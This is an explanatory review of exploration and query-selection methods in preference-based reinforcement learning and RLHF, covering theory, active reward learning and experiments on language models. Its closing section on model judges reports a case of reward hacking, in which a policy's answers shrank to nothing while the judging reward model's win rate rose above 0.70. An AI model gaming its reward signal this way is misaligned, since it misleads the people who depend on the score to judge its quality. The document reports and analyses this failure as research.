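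In simulations with 30 options, ten features and 2,000 rounds, GINOP had lower regret than three earlier methods, including Li and colleagues' Feel-Good Thompson sampling. In a second test, with a smooth non-linear reward function, it did about as well as the best existing method. Both new algorithms need a lot of computation with general reward functions, because they must search over pairs of answers and plausible reward functions at the same time.

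### When the KL penalty does the exploring

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, reach the opposite conclusion about the need for optimism. Their learner fits a reward function to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, adopts the best policy for it, and adds no bonus of any kind. The first answer comes from this policy and the second from the reference model. The regret includes the KL penalty but, like that of Qi and colleagues, leaves out the partner's losses. It is of order

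exp(1/β) · d · log T,

where d measures the complexity of the possible reward functions, and a further logarithm depends on how many there are. Regret that grows like log T is far lower than the √T that is unavoidable without a penalty. Zhao and colleagues had already obtained this rate with an optimistic method, but one that observed rewards directly.

The penalty helps in two ways. First, small errors cause very little loss. Suppose the reference model gives each of two answers half the time, and β = 1. If the true reward difference is 0.5, the best policy gives the better answer 62.2 per cent of the time. A learner that estimates the difference as 0.4 gives it 59.9 per cent of the time and loses 0.0012 per round. With an estimate of 0.3 it loses 0.0048, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. Errors typically shrink like 1/√t after t comparisons, so the loss per round shrinks like 1/t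 and the total over T rounds grows like log T. Without a penalty, the learner would lose nothing if its estimate favoured the right answer, and 0.5 per round if it didn't.

Second, when rewards are between 0 and 1, any policy that could be optimal gives every answer at least exp(−1/β) and at most exp(1/β) times as often as the reference model does. Data from the reference model therefore cover, at least to some extent, everything the best policy might do. Without a penalty, a greedy learner can stop trying the best option, as happened in the first section when one settled on the worst of three. That can't happen here, because the penalty keeps the learned policy random and the other answer in each pair always comes from the reference model.

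Wu and colleagues even prove a version for recorded data, where the learner doesn't explore. Suppose the recorded pairs come from the reference model, there are 100 candidate reward functions, and the learned policy must be within 0.01 of the best one with 95 per cent confidence. Their theorem then requires about 92,000 comparisons at β = 1 and 60 trillion at β = 0.1.

The difference comes from the factor exp(1/β), which limits how much more often the best policy can give an answer than the reference model does. As β shrinks, the best policy can rely on answers that rarely appear in the data. The next table shows this for an answer that the reference model gives once in a thousand times. That answer has a reward of 1, and all others have a reward of 0. The third column shows how much a learner loses per round if it hasn't found this answer and copies the reference model.

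| β | exp(1/β) | Loss per round | Rounds until exp(1/β) · ln T is less than √T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.0007 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 0.31 | 340 billion |
| 0.02 | 5 × 10²¹ | 0.86 | 3 × 10⁴⁷ |

Finding the rare answer adds little when the penalty for departing from the reference model is strong, because a policy that gave that answer often would be penalized too heavily, but when the penalty is weak, missing the answer means losing almost all of the reward.

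Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. A simple case suggests that greedy sampling can't avoid it entirely. Suppose there are only two answers and β = 0.1. The better one has a reward of 1 and a reference probability of e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, and the other has a reward of 0. The best policy would give the better answer half the time. A greedy learner that assumes equal rewards until it has data copies the reference model, so the better answer takes about 11,000 rounds on average to appear. The learner loses about 0.07 per round until then, or 760 in total. An optimistic learner that added a large enough bonus for the untested answer would try it almost immediately.

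Greedy sampling also has an advantage over VPO in Li and Yan's first example. The reference model gives the good answer a third of the time, so under greedy sampling that answer soon appears as a partner, whereas VPO's optimism keeps it out of the comparisons. The theorem of Wu and colleagues does not cover the second example, because it assumes that rewards differ by at most 1. Under that assumption the better answer wins at most 73 per cent of duels, which largely rules out saturation. With rewards up to 10 and a reference model that nearly always gives the worst answer, a long run of wins would mislead a greedy learner just as it misleads an optimistic one.

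The result doesn't require the Bradley–Terry model. If preferences contain cycles, the learner estimates the probability that one answer beats another for each pair, and adopts the policy that no opposing policy can beat on average when the KL penalty applies to both. The regret is of the same order, but is now measured against the strongest opponent.

Wu and colleagues also simulated six answers with randomly drawn contexts, under both kinds of preferences. Greedy sampling learned at about the same rate as optimistic methods, though its total regret was slightly higher towards the end. The simulations all used β = 1, where exp(1/β) is only about 2.7, so they don't test the much weaker penalties that developers have used for language models.

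## Choosing questions by what they reveal about the best policy

A learner that observes rewards gets feedback at every step, but comparisons have to come from a person, and the learner can ask about trajectories other than the two it has just run. A robot can practise in a simulator for hours, store everything it did, and then show a person a few pairs of recordings. It can therefore decide how to act separately from what to ask. Most of the methods so far make these decisions together, and even Wu and Sun's algorithm only decides whether to ask about the current pair.

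The earlier gamble example shows what the learner can gain by separating them. Duels between the gamble and the policy that pays 7 or −9 gave only 0.028 nats on average about the gamble's unknown payoff X, because only a quarter of them compared X with 7. A learner that stores its trajectories can wait until it has one that paid X and one that paid 7, and ask only about those. An answer then gives 0.111 nats, so removing all uncertainty about X could take as few as 7 questions instead of 25.

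The learner in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) collects many pairs of trajectories before asking any questions, then uses D-optimal design, a statistical method for planning experiments, to pick the comparisons that together reveal most about the reward weights. Because it picks them as a batch, several people can answer at once. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), the learner takes every question from a fixed set of recordings and doesn't act while it learns the reward.

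### Questions that reveal nothing

An early rule for choosing questions, *volume removal*, turned out to have a serious flaw, which Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, identified. The learner gives each candidate reward function a weight, and the weights add up to 1. After an answer, it multiplies each weight by the probability of that answer under that candidate. The total falls below 1, and the rule selects the question with the largest expected fall. For two options this is

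1 − p² − (1 − p)²,

where p is the probability, averaged over the candidates, that the first option wins. The expression is largest, at 0.5, when p is one half.

If the two trajectories are identical, every candidate gives each answer a probability of one half, so either answer halves every weight. The volume removed is 0.5, the highest possible, but the relative plausibility of the candidates doesn't change. Comparing the earlier option worth 0 or 2 with a partner worth 0 gives a p of 0.69 and removes a volume of only 0.43, although the answer provides 0.090 nats of information. Volume removal therefore ranks the uninformative question higher. Bıyık and colleagues explain that the rule worked in practice only because the search for the best question usually got stuck on one with a lower score.

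They propose choosing the question with the most mutual information between the answer and the reward function:

H(answer) − average of H(answer | reward function).

The earlier calculations for a single comparison also took the learner's uncertainty about the answer and subtracted the part that comes from the person's own randomness. For identical trajectories both terms are 0.693 nats, so the difference is zero, the lowest possible value. A learner using volume removal might ask a question that is nearly as bad, such as whether a household robot should move at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Choosing by mutual information avoids such questions and favours ones whose answer the learner can't predict but the person can give confidently.

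Bıyık and colleagues learned the reward weights faster with the mutual-information rule in four simulated environments. They also tested the rule with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a physical robot. Each participant answered 15 questions from each rule, in random order. Participants found the mutual-information questions easier, and in the simulated tasks they preferred the resulting behaviour. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports the same advantage in a longer study. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) extends the rule to rewards that aren't linear in known features.

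If each question carries a penalty, the learner can subtract it from the information the question would provide and stop when no question is worth asking. But this rule gives equal weight to all information about the reward function, whether or not it affects what the learner should do.

### The difference between two policies

In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) count only information that helps to find a good policy. Their example is a robot that collects food for a person and can take only four steps. Two policies might be best. Both collect a cherry and neither can reach a pear, so they differ only in whether they add an apple or some corn. The robot therefore needs ratings of only the apple and the corn, but it would ask about all four foods if it were trying to learn the whole reward function.

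Suppose the four rewards are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. Rating noise also has variance 1, and comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model. The table shows the information in the first answer, in nats.

| Question | About all four rewards | About the difference between the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the cherry | 0.347 | 0 |
| Rate the apple | 0.347 | 0.144 |
| Compare the cherry with the pear | 0.154 | 0 |
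| Compare the apple with the cherry | 0.154 | 0.034 |
| Compare the apple with the corn | 0.154 | 0.154 |

The learning target also affects whether ratings or comparisons are more useful. A learner that wants to know all the rewards should ask for a rating of any one food, while one that wants to know which policy is better should compare the apple with the corn. Earlier, a comparison of two equally good options was worth only a quarter of a reading, but one option's reward was already known. Here both rewards are unknown, so a learner that uses ratings has to divide them between the two foods. If the foods are about equally good, estimating the difference with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 400 ratings in total or about 400 comparisons.

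Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL) automates this choice. It draws several reward functions from its posterior and finds the best policy for each, as in Thompson sampling. These are its candidate policies. For each one it estimates how often the policy visits every state. Let v be the difference between the visit counts of two candidates. Their difference in return is then v · r, where r lists the rewards of all states. If the posterior is normal with covariance Σ, this difference has variance vᵀΣv. IDRL picks the two candidates for which the variance is largest, then asks the question that is expected to reduce it most. If an answer returns c · r plus noise of variance σ², the reduction is

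(vᵀΣc)² / (cᵀΣc + σ²).

For a rating of the cherry, this is zero. Both policies collect it, so v has a zero in that position.

Lindner and colleagues reject maximising information about which policy is best, because the learner would have to track a probability for every possible policy and would spend questions on deciding between policies with almost the same return. Their method, IDRL, first picks a pair of candidate policies by the variance of the difference in their returns, ignoring the estimated difference itself. It would therefore ask about a pair in which one policy leads by an estimated 10 with a standard deviation of 3 before a pair estimated to be level with a standard deviation of 1, even though the better policy in the first pair is already almost certain. Out-of-date candidates can include such a pair, but fresh draws from the posterior seldom do, because the weaker policy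 is almost never best.

Despite its name, IDRL chooses questions only for the information they provide, without weighing it against regret. Lindner and colleagues assume that running policies uses almost no resources and that only the final policy matters, so a low-reward trajectory does no harm if it makes a good question. IDRL measures information with the directed information gain of Kirschner and colleagues, but omits the regret in the numerator of the information ratio. A robot that has to perform well while it learns would still need the full ratio.

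### How many questions IDRL needed

All the answers in these experiments came from a program that knew the true reward. Lindner and colleagues tested both ratings and comparisons of single states in three small environments. With both formats, IDRL found better policies with fewer questions, although its estimates of the rewards were usually less accurate overall. The tests provide little evidence about which format is better for people. In the largest environment, a grid with ten kinds of object, a rating was the object's reward, so ten ratings could reveal all the rewards, while a comparison gave only a yes-or-no answer.

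The advantage was clearest in a corridor of 13 cells, where a simulated robot has to move to a goal cell and stop. The program rated short clips of the robot's behaviour. The table shows the regret of the final policy after 20 ratings, averaged over 30 runs.

| How the learner chose its questions | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about the whole reward function | 13.3 | 17.2 |
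| Largest expected improvement on the best rating so far | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Seeking information about the whole reward function did no better than asking at random, because the learner spread its questions over the entire corridor. IDRL first asked about clips near the starting point and moved on as its policy improved. It needed about 40 hours of computing per run, while the other rules needed two or three. Updating the candidates only once cut that time by half to three quarters but lost much of IDRL's advantage.

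IDRL's advantage was smaller with comparisons. In a driving simulation, where the reward depends on only a few features, IDRL was slightly better than the mutual-information rule. Lindner and colleagues then used neural networks on eight standard movement tasks, with 1,400 comparisons of clips per run. IDRL learned faster on average. It was clearly better on some tasks, about equal on others, and worse than random questions on a few, including HalfCheetah, the only task on which they had tuned its settings. The 20 ratings in the corridor and the 1,400 comparisons here don't show how many comparisons one rating is worth, because the tasks, reward models and learning algorithms all differed.

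The neural-network version of IDRL assumes the Bradley–Terry model. It accounts for saturation because each comparison adds precision to the approximate posterior in proportion to the slope of the link function at the estimated reward difference. In the driving simulation, IDRL used the linear model of Kirschner and colleagues, which does not correct for saturation.

### Comparing only the best policies

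Another rule that focuses on policies is *maximum regret*, which Wilde and colleagues proposed in 2020. It selects two plausible reward functions where the best trajectory for each is poor under the other, and a person then compares those two trajectories. The two reward functions predict different winners, so the person's choice helps decide between them.

This can fail when outcomes depend on chance. In the gamble example, maximum regret, like Thompson sampling, compares the gamble with the safe policy. It never uses the more revealing policy, whose reward is 7 or −9, because that policy is never the best. IDRL can use it because its questions can be about any stored trajectory, not only those of the candidate policies.

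Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model learned for one environment may be of little use in another. If the robot that collects food later moves to a kitchen where it can reach the pear, it will not have learned what the pear is worth. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) let the designer choose which aspects of the reward must be learned correctly. The designer supplies a measure of how well two reward functions agree, for example on the ranking of trajectories in the kitchen. The learner then picks the question whose answer should, on average, make two reward functions drawn at random from its posterior agree most. Maximising mutual information with the reward weights is a special case of this rule. In tests that included simulated assistive robots and language data, the rewards learned this way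 transferred up to 85 per cent better to new settings.

### A bonus for acting

Choosing questions well doesn't help if the stored trajectories contain nothing worth asking about. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore change how the learner acts. Their method, RUNE, trains three neural networks on the same comparisons, each from a different random start, and uses the reward

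average of the three predictions + β · standard deviation of the three predictions.

The standard deviation is large where the networks' predictions differ, which is usually where the comparisons so far provide little information. A separate rule chooses the questions by selecting pairs of trajectories for which the networks' predictions of the winner differ. It never favours a pair of identical trajectories, because all the networks predict an even chance for each.

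Like the reward term in the Approximate-IDS of Qi and colleagues, the bonus does not depend on whether a comparison could resolve the uncertainty. This matters less in RUNE, because the learner chooses the pair afterwards and can find a suitable partner among its stored trajectories. The bonus is also much smaller than the theory of regularised IDS suggests. Predicted rewards lie between −1 and 1, and β starts at 0.05 and decays, so the bonus never exceeds about 0.06 per step.

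Liang and colleagues added RUNE to two existing methods and tested it on simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. The average success rate was higher with RUNE in 12 of 14 combinations of task and number of comparisons, and equal in the other two. On the button-pressing task, the rate was 0.51 with RUNE using 10,000 comparisons, and 0.46 without RUNE using 20,000 comparisons.

However, each average covers only five runs. With 500 comparisons, for example, the success rate for closing a door rose from 0.8 without RUNE to 1 with it. The standard deviation without RUNE was 0.4, which is what results if four runs always succeed and one always fails, so the whole improvement may come from a single run. The program that answered the questions also never made a mistake, whereas a person would make some.

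Later methods make the two decisions separately. *SENIOR* (2025) selects pairs of clips that differ clearly in their motion, and rewards a robot for visiting unfamiliar states that people seem to prefer. *SPEAR* (2026) predicts whether a question will get a usable answer before asking it, though the answers come from a model, rather than a person, that interprets images and text.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

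The experiments with IDRL and RUNE are four to five years old, and more recent work supports the older mutual-information rule in one respect. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared five ways of estimating a neural network's uncertainty on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 questions per run. It tried mutual information, disagreement, and uncertainty about the answer as rules for choosing questions. Mutual information was the only rule with which all five methods predicted new answers at least as well as they did with random questions.

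When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the learned rewards, all five methods led to similar performance, equal to or slightly below that of policies trained on the true reward. Better predictions of a person's answers therefore didn't lead to clearly better behaviour. The main experiments again used simulated answers. With answers from crowd workers, none of the methods predicted well, which Zhou and Biyik attribute to differences between the workers' preferences. They didn't test a rule like IDRL's, which might have led to larger differences in performance between the policies.

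*Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) found a similar gap with ten simulated users. Compared with the best earlier method, its questions reduced the error in the learned reward by 84 per cent in a grid world and 97 per cent in a route-planning task. Policy accuracy rose by only 5 and 1 percentage points, respectively. In route planning, accuracy was already about 90 per cent before the first question, which left little room for improvement. For language models, it is also unclear whether choosing questions is worth the effort, as the title of *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) suggests.

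Mutual information has another weakness late in learning. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) points out that the rule favours trajectories with equal estimated rewards. Once the estimate is nearly right, these trajectories differ in ways the user doesn't care about, and they may be poor. A user who watches a real robot perform them sees little sign that it has learned anything.

Researchers still work on both kinds of target. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot still seeks information about its reward weights, but it asks about the task features that its other evidence leaves uncertain. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses demonstrations instead of comparisons. It makes the same distinction as Lindner and colleagues, because a learner that seeks information about the reward may ask about states it already knows to avoid.

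*Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) applies the idea to medicine. Clinicians compare pairs of possible outcomes, such as a longer life with more side effects and a shorter one with fewer. For each type of patient, the best policy depends only on the proportion for whom the treated outcome is preferable. The learner therefore chooses the comparison that reveals the most about these proportions, averaged over the patients it will treat.

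## Experiments on language models

A language model can write any number of answers to a prompt, so the learner never runs out of pairs to ask about. In standard practice, raters compare two answers drawn at random. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) tested whether a learner does better if it chooses the pair. Two of them, Hao and Van Roy, had earlier helped develop the theory of IDS.

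In the experiments, Gemini Nano, a small Google model, generates 100 answers to each prompt. The learner picks two, a simulated rater chooses between them, and the learner updates its reward model after every 32 comparisons. Gemini Nano itself never changes. To measure progress, the researchers have it generate 100 answers to a new prompt and keep the one with the highest estimated reward. The *win rate* is the probability that the rater prefers this answer to an ordinary one from Gemini Nano, averaged over 2,048 prompts.

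### An ensemble in place of a posterior

Nobody can compute an exact posterior over the weights of a large neural network, so Dwaracherla and colleagues use an *epistemic neural network* (ENN). Its inputs are the prompt, the answer and an epistemic index z, and each value of z gives a different reward function. Drawing z at random replaces drawing a reward function from the posterior.

Their ENN is an ensemble of ten small networks, and z selects which one to use. All ten start from different random weights and take the same summary of the answer as input, which Gemini Nano computes in its last layer. During training, a penalty keeps each network close to its starting point, so their outputs agree only where the comparisons make them. Using more than about ten networks brought little improvement.

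An ensemble's average prediction doesn't show how well it represents uncertainty. Suppose half the networks give the first answer a 90 per cent chance of winning and the other half give it 10 per cent. The average is 50 per cent, which a single network would also predict if it rated the two answers equally. But if two raters judge the same pair, the ensemble predicts an 82 per cent chance that they will agree, while the single network predicts 50 per cent. After 40,000 comparisons, the ENN and an ordinary reward model predicted single judgements about equally well, but the ENN was much better at predicting several judgements together.

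### Four ways to choose a pair

*Passive exploration* picks two different answers at random. *Boltzmann exploration* uses a reward model without uncertainty estimates and draws two of the 100 answers with probabilities proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is the estimated reward. Small values of τ worked best, and with these the rule nearly always compared the answers with the highest estimated rewards.

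For each pair, *Infomax* uses the ENN to calculate the probability that the first answer wins under different values of z, then picks the pair for which this probability has the highest variance. Twice this variance is at most the mutual information between the rater's choice and the reward function. In the earlier example of an option worth 0 or 2, twice the variance is 0.107 with a partner at 1, 0.073 with a partner at 0 and 0.00002 with a partner at −5, while the mutual information is 0.111, 0.090 and 0.00125 nats. Infomax therefore ranks these partners in the same order as mutual information does, and it avoids saturated comparisons.

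*Double Thompson sampling* is the top-two rule discussed earlier, with random values of z in place of draws from an exact posterior. If 30 redraws don't produce a second answer different from the first, it picks the second answer at random.

Double Thompson sampling did best in the experiments of Dwaracherla and colleagues, who plot win rates averaged over five runs. Passive exploration needed 30,000 comparisons to reach a win rate that double Thompson sampling reached with about a tenth as many. Boltzmann exploration was the best of the rules without uncertainty estimates, but double Thompson sampling clearly beat it. Infomax learned quickly at first but later fell far behind.

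### Why information alone fell behind

Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax keeps selecting answers for feedback when they are already known to be poor. To see how this can happen, suppose four answers have independent, normally distributed rewards. Two good answers each have an estimated reward of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and two poor ones each have an estimated reward of −1 with a standard deviation of 1.

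| Pair | Variance of the win probability | Information (nats) | Expected regret | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two good answers | 0.025 | 0.053 | 0.28 | 1.5 |
| The two poor answers | 0.068 | 0.154 | 3.28 | 70 |

Infomax compares the two poor answers, although the chance that either is the best of the four is below 1 per cent. Double Thompson sampling almost always compares the two good answers, and IDS would too if it had to choose between these two pairs. None of the four rules calculates the information ratio, so the experiment tests the information term alone against a rule that favours answers that might be best.

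The comparison between infomax and double Thompson sampling isolates the effect of the selection rule fairly well, since both use the same kind of ENN, the same candidates and the same rater. Dwaracherla and colleagues tuned each learner's settings separately, though, and infomax benefited from more training steps per batch than the others. The comparison with passive exploration isolates the selection rule less well, because they didn't test an ENN that learns from passive pairs. However, the two kinds of reward model predicted single judgements equally well, so the ensemble alone probably doesn't explain a tenfold saving.

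The rater was a reward model built on Gemini Pro, a much larger model, and trained on human comparisons. It agreed with about 75 per cent of people's choices in data it hadn't seen. In the experiments it drew each preference at random from the Bradley–Terry model, and two answers to the same question matched only 62 per cent of the time on average. The chance of two different answers is 2p(1 − p), which is twice the link slope, so the average slope was 0.19, not far below the maximum of 0.25. Saturation, which is central to much of the theory, was therefore rare with this rater.

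### Training the language model at the same time

Choosing the best of 100 answers from a fixed model can't produce anything the model wouldn't write by itself. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) also train the language model as comparisons arrive. They use a version of Google's Gemma with nine billion weights and about 200,000 training prompts on topics such as writing, coding, mathematics and science. The rater is again a model, this time a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback.

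The experiments compare four methods. Offline RLHF collects all its comparisons from the original model, fits a reward model and then trains the policy. Periodic RLHF retrains from the original model after every 25,600 comparisons, using all the data so far, and collects new pairs from the latest policy. Online RLHF updates both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. Information-directed exploration adds an epistemic neural network (ENN) to online RLHF and uses it to choose which pairs to compare.

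For every prompt, the current policy generates 16 answers, which form 120 possible pairs. Online RLHF sends a random pair to the rater, while information-directed exploration sends the pair whose win probability varies most across an ensemble of 100 networks. This is the infomax rule of 2024, which has no term for regret despite the method's name. Each member of the ensemble adds the output of a small trained network to that of a fixed random one. Where comparisons are lacking, training has not corrected for the random part, so the members' outputs differ.

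One prompt asks whether a remark about drinking water is positive or negative and requests no explanation. The least informative of the possible response pairs was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", where a rater could only express a preference about wording. The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

Infomax may have worked better here than in 2024 because the candidates come from a policy that improves. A fixed model always produces some poor answers, but a policy that learns from each batch gradually stops producing them, so infomax, which ignores regret, wastes fewer questions on them. Asghari and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they didn't include double Thompson sampling in their comparison.

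### Measured and projected gains

Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF with 200,000. This gain of more than ten times is a measurement, made with the simulated rater on 1,000 new prompts. The more striking claim, that a million labels would do the work of a billion, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fit the formula

win rate after n labels = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

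to the curve of each method, with separate values of a and b, and extend both curves. A million labels is five times the number of training prompts in the experiment, and a billion is 5,000 times that number.

The projected gain depends strongly on the exponents. If 20,000 labels match 200,000 offline labels and a million match a billion, b must be about 2.2 times as large for information-directed exploration as for offline RLHF. With a ratio of 1.8 from the same starting point, a million labels would match about 230 million, and the gain would be 230 instead of 1,000. The formula also assumes that both methods approach a win rate of 1, but Asghari and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that RLHF improves little with much more preference data. If offline RLHF levelled off below the other curve, it could not catch up with any number of labels, and the gain could not be expressed as a ratio of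 labels.

### How much the choice of pairs contributed

The tenfold gain of 2024 came mainly from choosing pairs, but the gain of 2026 also includes the effects of updating the policy throughout and changing the training rule. The basic rule raises or lowers the probability of an answer in proportion to p − ½, where p is the estimated chance that it beats the other answer in its pair. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive number ε, which they call an *affirmative nudge*, to this signal. For example, if p is 0.6 for one answer and 0.4 for the other, a nudge of ε = 0.02 changes their signals from 0.1 and −0.1 to 0.12 and −0.08.

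Without the nudge, online RLHF improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply. Keeping an earlier version of the policy or lowering the learning rate reduced the decline, but both gave worse results than the nudge. A second test removed the reward model and trained the policy directly on the comparisons. This did somewhat better than offline RLHF but was not competitive with the full online method. Both tests concern online learning in general and don't measure the value of infomax.

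Online RLHF with random pairs is the closest control for infomax, because it updates just as often and uses the same nudge. Its reward model has a simpler final layer, but Asghari and colleagues report that the more complex layer didn't help the other methods. The ensemble isn't used to score answers when the policy trains, so it affects learning only through the pairs it selects. Infomax had a higher win rate than this control, which supports choosing pairs by information. But Asghari and colleagues report the saving in labels only relative to offline RLHF, so their headline figures don't separate the effect of choosing pairs by information from the effect of updating online.

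Even this control doesn't show that the reward model learned more from the informative pairs. In online RLHF, the policy also trains directly on the two answers that the rater compared. The information-directed version appears from its description to do the same, so choosing two very different answers may help the policy even if the reward model learns nothing extra from them.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) separate the components further in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights to summarise posts, again with a reward model as the rater. Their method, SEA, combines online updating, an ensemble that helps choose pairs, and extra training on labels that the ensemble produces. SEA matched the win rates of online learning with random pairs while using between a fifth and a half as many labels.

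Tests on the smallest model show two sources of this saving. Choosing pairs with the ensemble gave better results than choosing them at random, and adding the ensemble's own labels improved the results further. Liu and colleagues also tested a system like that of Dwaracherla and colleagues, which keeps the language model fixed and picks the best of several answers. This system stopped improving once its reward model had converged, while systems that also trained the language model continued to improve.

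### Good answers now or a good model later

Liu and colleagues also compared three ways of using their ensemble. The first takes the pair whose reward difference is most uncertain, which is close to infomax but ignores saturation. The second is double Thompson sampling. The third takes the best answer under one random draw and pairs it with the answer whose chance of winning against it is most uncertain.

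Double Thompson sampling produced the best answers during learning, and the pure uncertainty rule produced the worst. The trained model improved fastest under the mixed rule, followed by the uncertainty rule and then double Thompson sampling. Answer quality during learning matters for a chatbot that learns from its own users, but a company that pays raters to read its test answers cares only about the final model.

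These results seem to conflict with those of 2024, when double Thompson sampling overtook infomax in final performance. Differences in how the systems learn may explain this. Dwaracherla and colleagues trained only a reward model, but Liu and colleagues also trained the policy on the selected pairs, using DPO or a similar method. Liu and colleagues point out that double Thompson sampling tends to compare two good answers, which produces only small updates to the policy.

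The mixed rule comes closest to the idea behind IDS, since it uses both reward and information. It also resembles the rule of Zhang and colleagues. However, the mixed rule doesn't weigh reward against information. Once it has fixed the first answer, it picks the second for information alone, even if that answer is poor, which is sensible with paid raters.

### Pairs that differ in quality

Information-seeking rules did much worse in an independent test. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected answers to each prompt from 30 open-weight models of 12 families. An ENN and a selection rule picked two answers per prompt, and a large language model judged which was better. The researchers then trained the same eight-billion-weight model on each data set with DPO and tested it on mathematics, instruction-following, factual accuracy and general answer quality.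 They also trained a separate reward model on each data set. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, which scored 0.506 on the four tests and 0.290 on the reward-model test.

| How the rule chose pairs | Mean of four tests after DPO | Reward-model test |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Best answer in one draw, worst in another | +0.127 | +0.312 |
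| Largest plausible difference in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 in the first column and 0.02 in the second as significant. By this standard, infomax and double Thompson sampling were both worse than random pairs for training with DPO. In the reward-model test, infomax did about as well as random pairs, and double Thompson sampling did worse. The last two rules, which Melikidze and colleagues designed to find large differences in quality, did best. With 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons, these two rules produced better models after DPO than random pairs did with 60,000.

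This is puzzling in terms of information theory, because a comparison with a predictable winner provides almost no information. But DPO raises the probability of the winning answer relative to the losing one, so the policy can learn from a pair even when the ENN could already predict the winner. Information gain measures how much the reward model learns, but the benefit to the policy also depends on the answers themselves. This doesn't fully explain the second column, where the last rule also improved a reward model significantly more than infomax did.

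The design also differs from that of Asghari and colleagues in that the policy never writes any of the answers it learns from and trains only after the data set is complete. The ranking also depends partly on the training method. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, random pairs and double Thompson sampling did much better, although they needed large data sets. The results are therefore strong evidence against using infomax to build a fixed data set for DPO, but weaker evidence about online learning with a separate reward model.

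### When random pairs are enough

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests online learning, in which the policy writes the candidate answers. Its experiments use four models with at most seven billion parameters, three runs per setting, and several reward models and versions of GPT-5 as judges. The selection rule, *active preference learning* (APL), first picks the prompts on which the policy's answers vary most. From those prompts, it then takes the candidate pairs whose two answers differ most in the policy's implicit reward.

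When GPT-5-mini judged harmlessness, random pairs gave higher win rates than APL with all three models tested: 0.86 against 0.79 for Llama-3.2-3B, 0.85 against 0.66 for Qwen3-1.7B, and 0.69 against 0.65 for Gemma-2B. When a strong open reward model was the judge, the two methods had nearly equal win rates for two of these models, and random pairs did better for the third. Each cycle of choosing pairs and training took 181 seconds with APL and 9 seconds with random pairs.

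Liu and colleagues had already found that APL's advantage shrank as models grew. APL learned much faster than random pair selection with the one-billion-weight model, but no faster with the largest. Similarly, XPO, one of the optimistic methods whose weaknesses Li and Yan analysed in theory, helped slightly with the smallest model and fell short with the larger ones.

Neither result for APL is strong evidence about infomax, because APL doesn't estimate how much the learner could still find out about the reward. A prompt may produce varied answers just because it has many good ones. A large difference in implied reward means that the policy already favors one answer to win, which is nearly the opposite of infomax's criterion. APL is more like the successful rules of Melikidze and colleagues, yet it didn't share their success. This may be because answers from a single policy differ less in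 quality than answers from 30 models, or because the policy's implied reward predicts the judge's opinion poorly.

Other active methods have had better results. *ActiveDPO* (2025) also derives its selection rule from the reward implied by the language model, and reports efficient learning across several models and data sets. SE-POPO, introduced in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, matched and sometimes beat methods with passive or active exploration.

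### Judges that are models

In all the experiments detailed here, models supplied the comparisons. This makes it possible to collect hundreds of thousands of labels, but a policy can learn to exploit the judging model's mistakes. In an extreme example from *Random Is Hard to Beat*, the average answer during one run with Gemma-2B shrank from 206 characters until, after 500 steps, all 16 sampled answers were empty. Meanwhile, the win rate according to the reward model that judged them had risen above 0.70.

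APL sometimes prevented such failures. With the same judge and model, random pairs lowered the average score on general ability tests by 9.6 percentage points, while APL left it almost unchanged. The standard deviation of 15.9 points across only three runs suggests that one or two of the runs with random pairs collapsed. The two methods differed much less on the stronger models.

Asghari and colleagues use the same simulated rater to label the training pairs and to calculate the win rates. Using new prompts for the final evaluation guards against memorising the training questions but not against exploiting the rater. Having human raters, or at least a different judge, compare the trained models would show how much of the tenfold gain remains.
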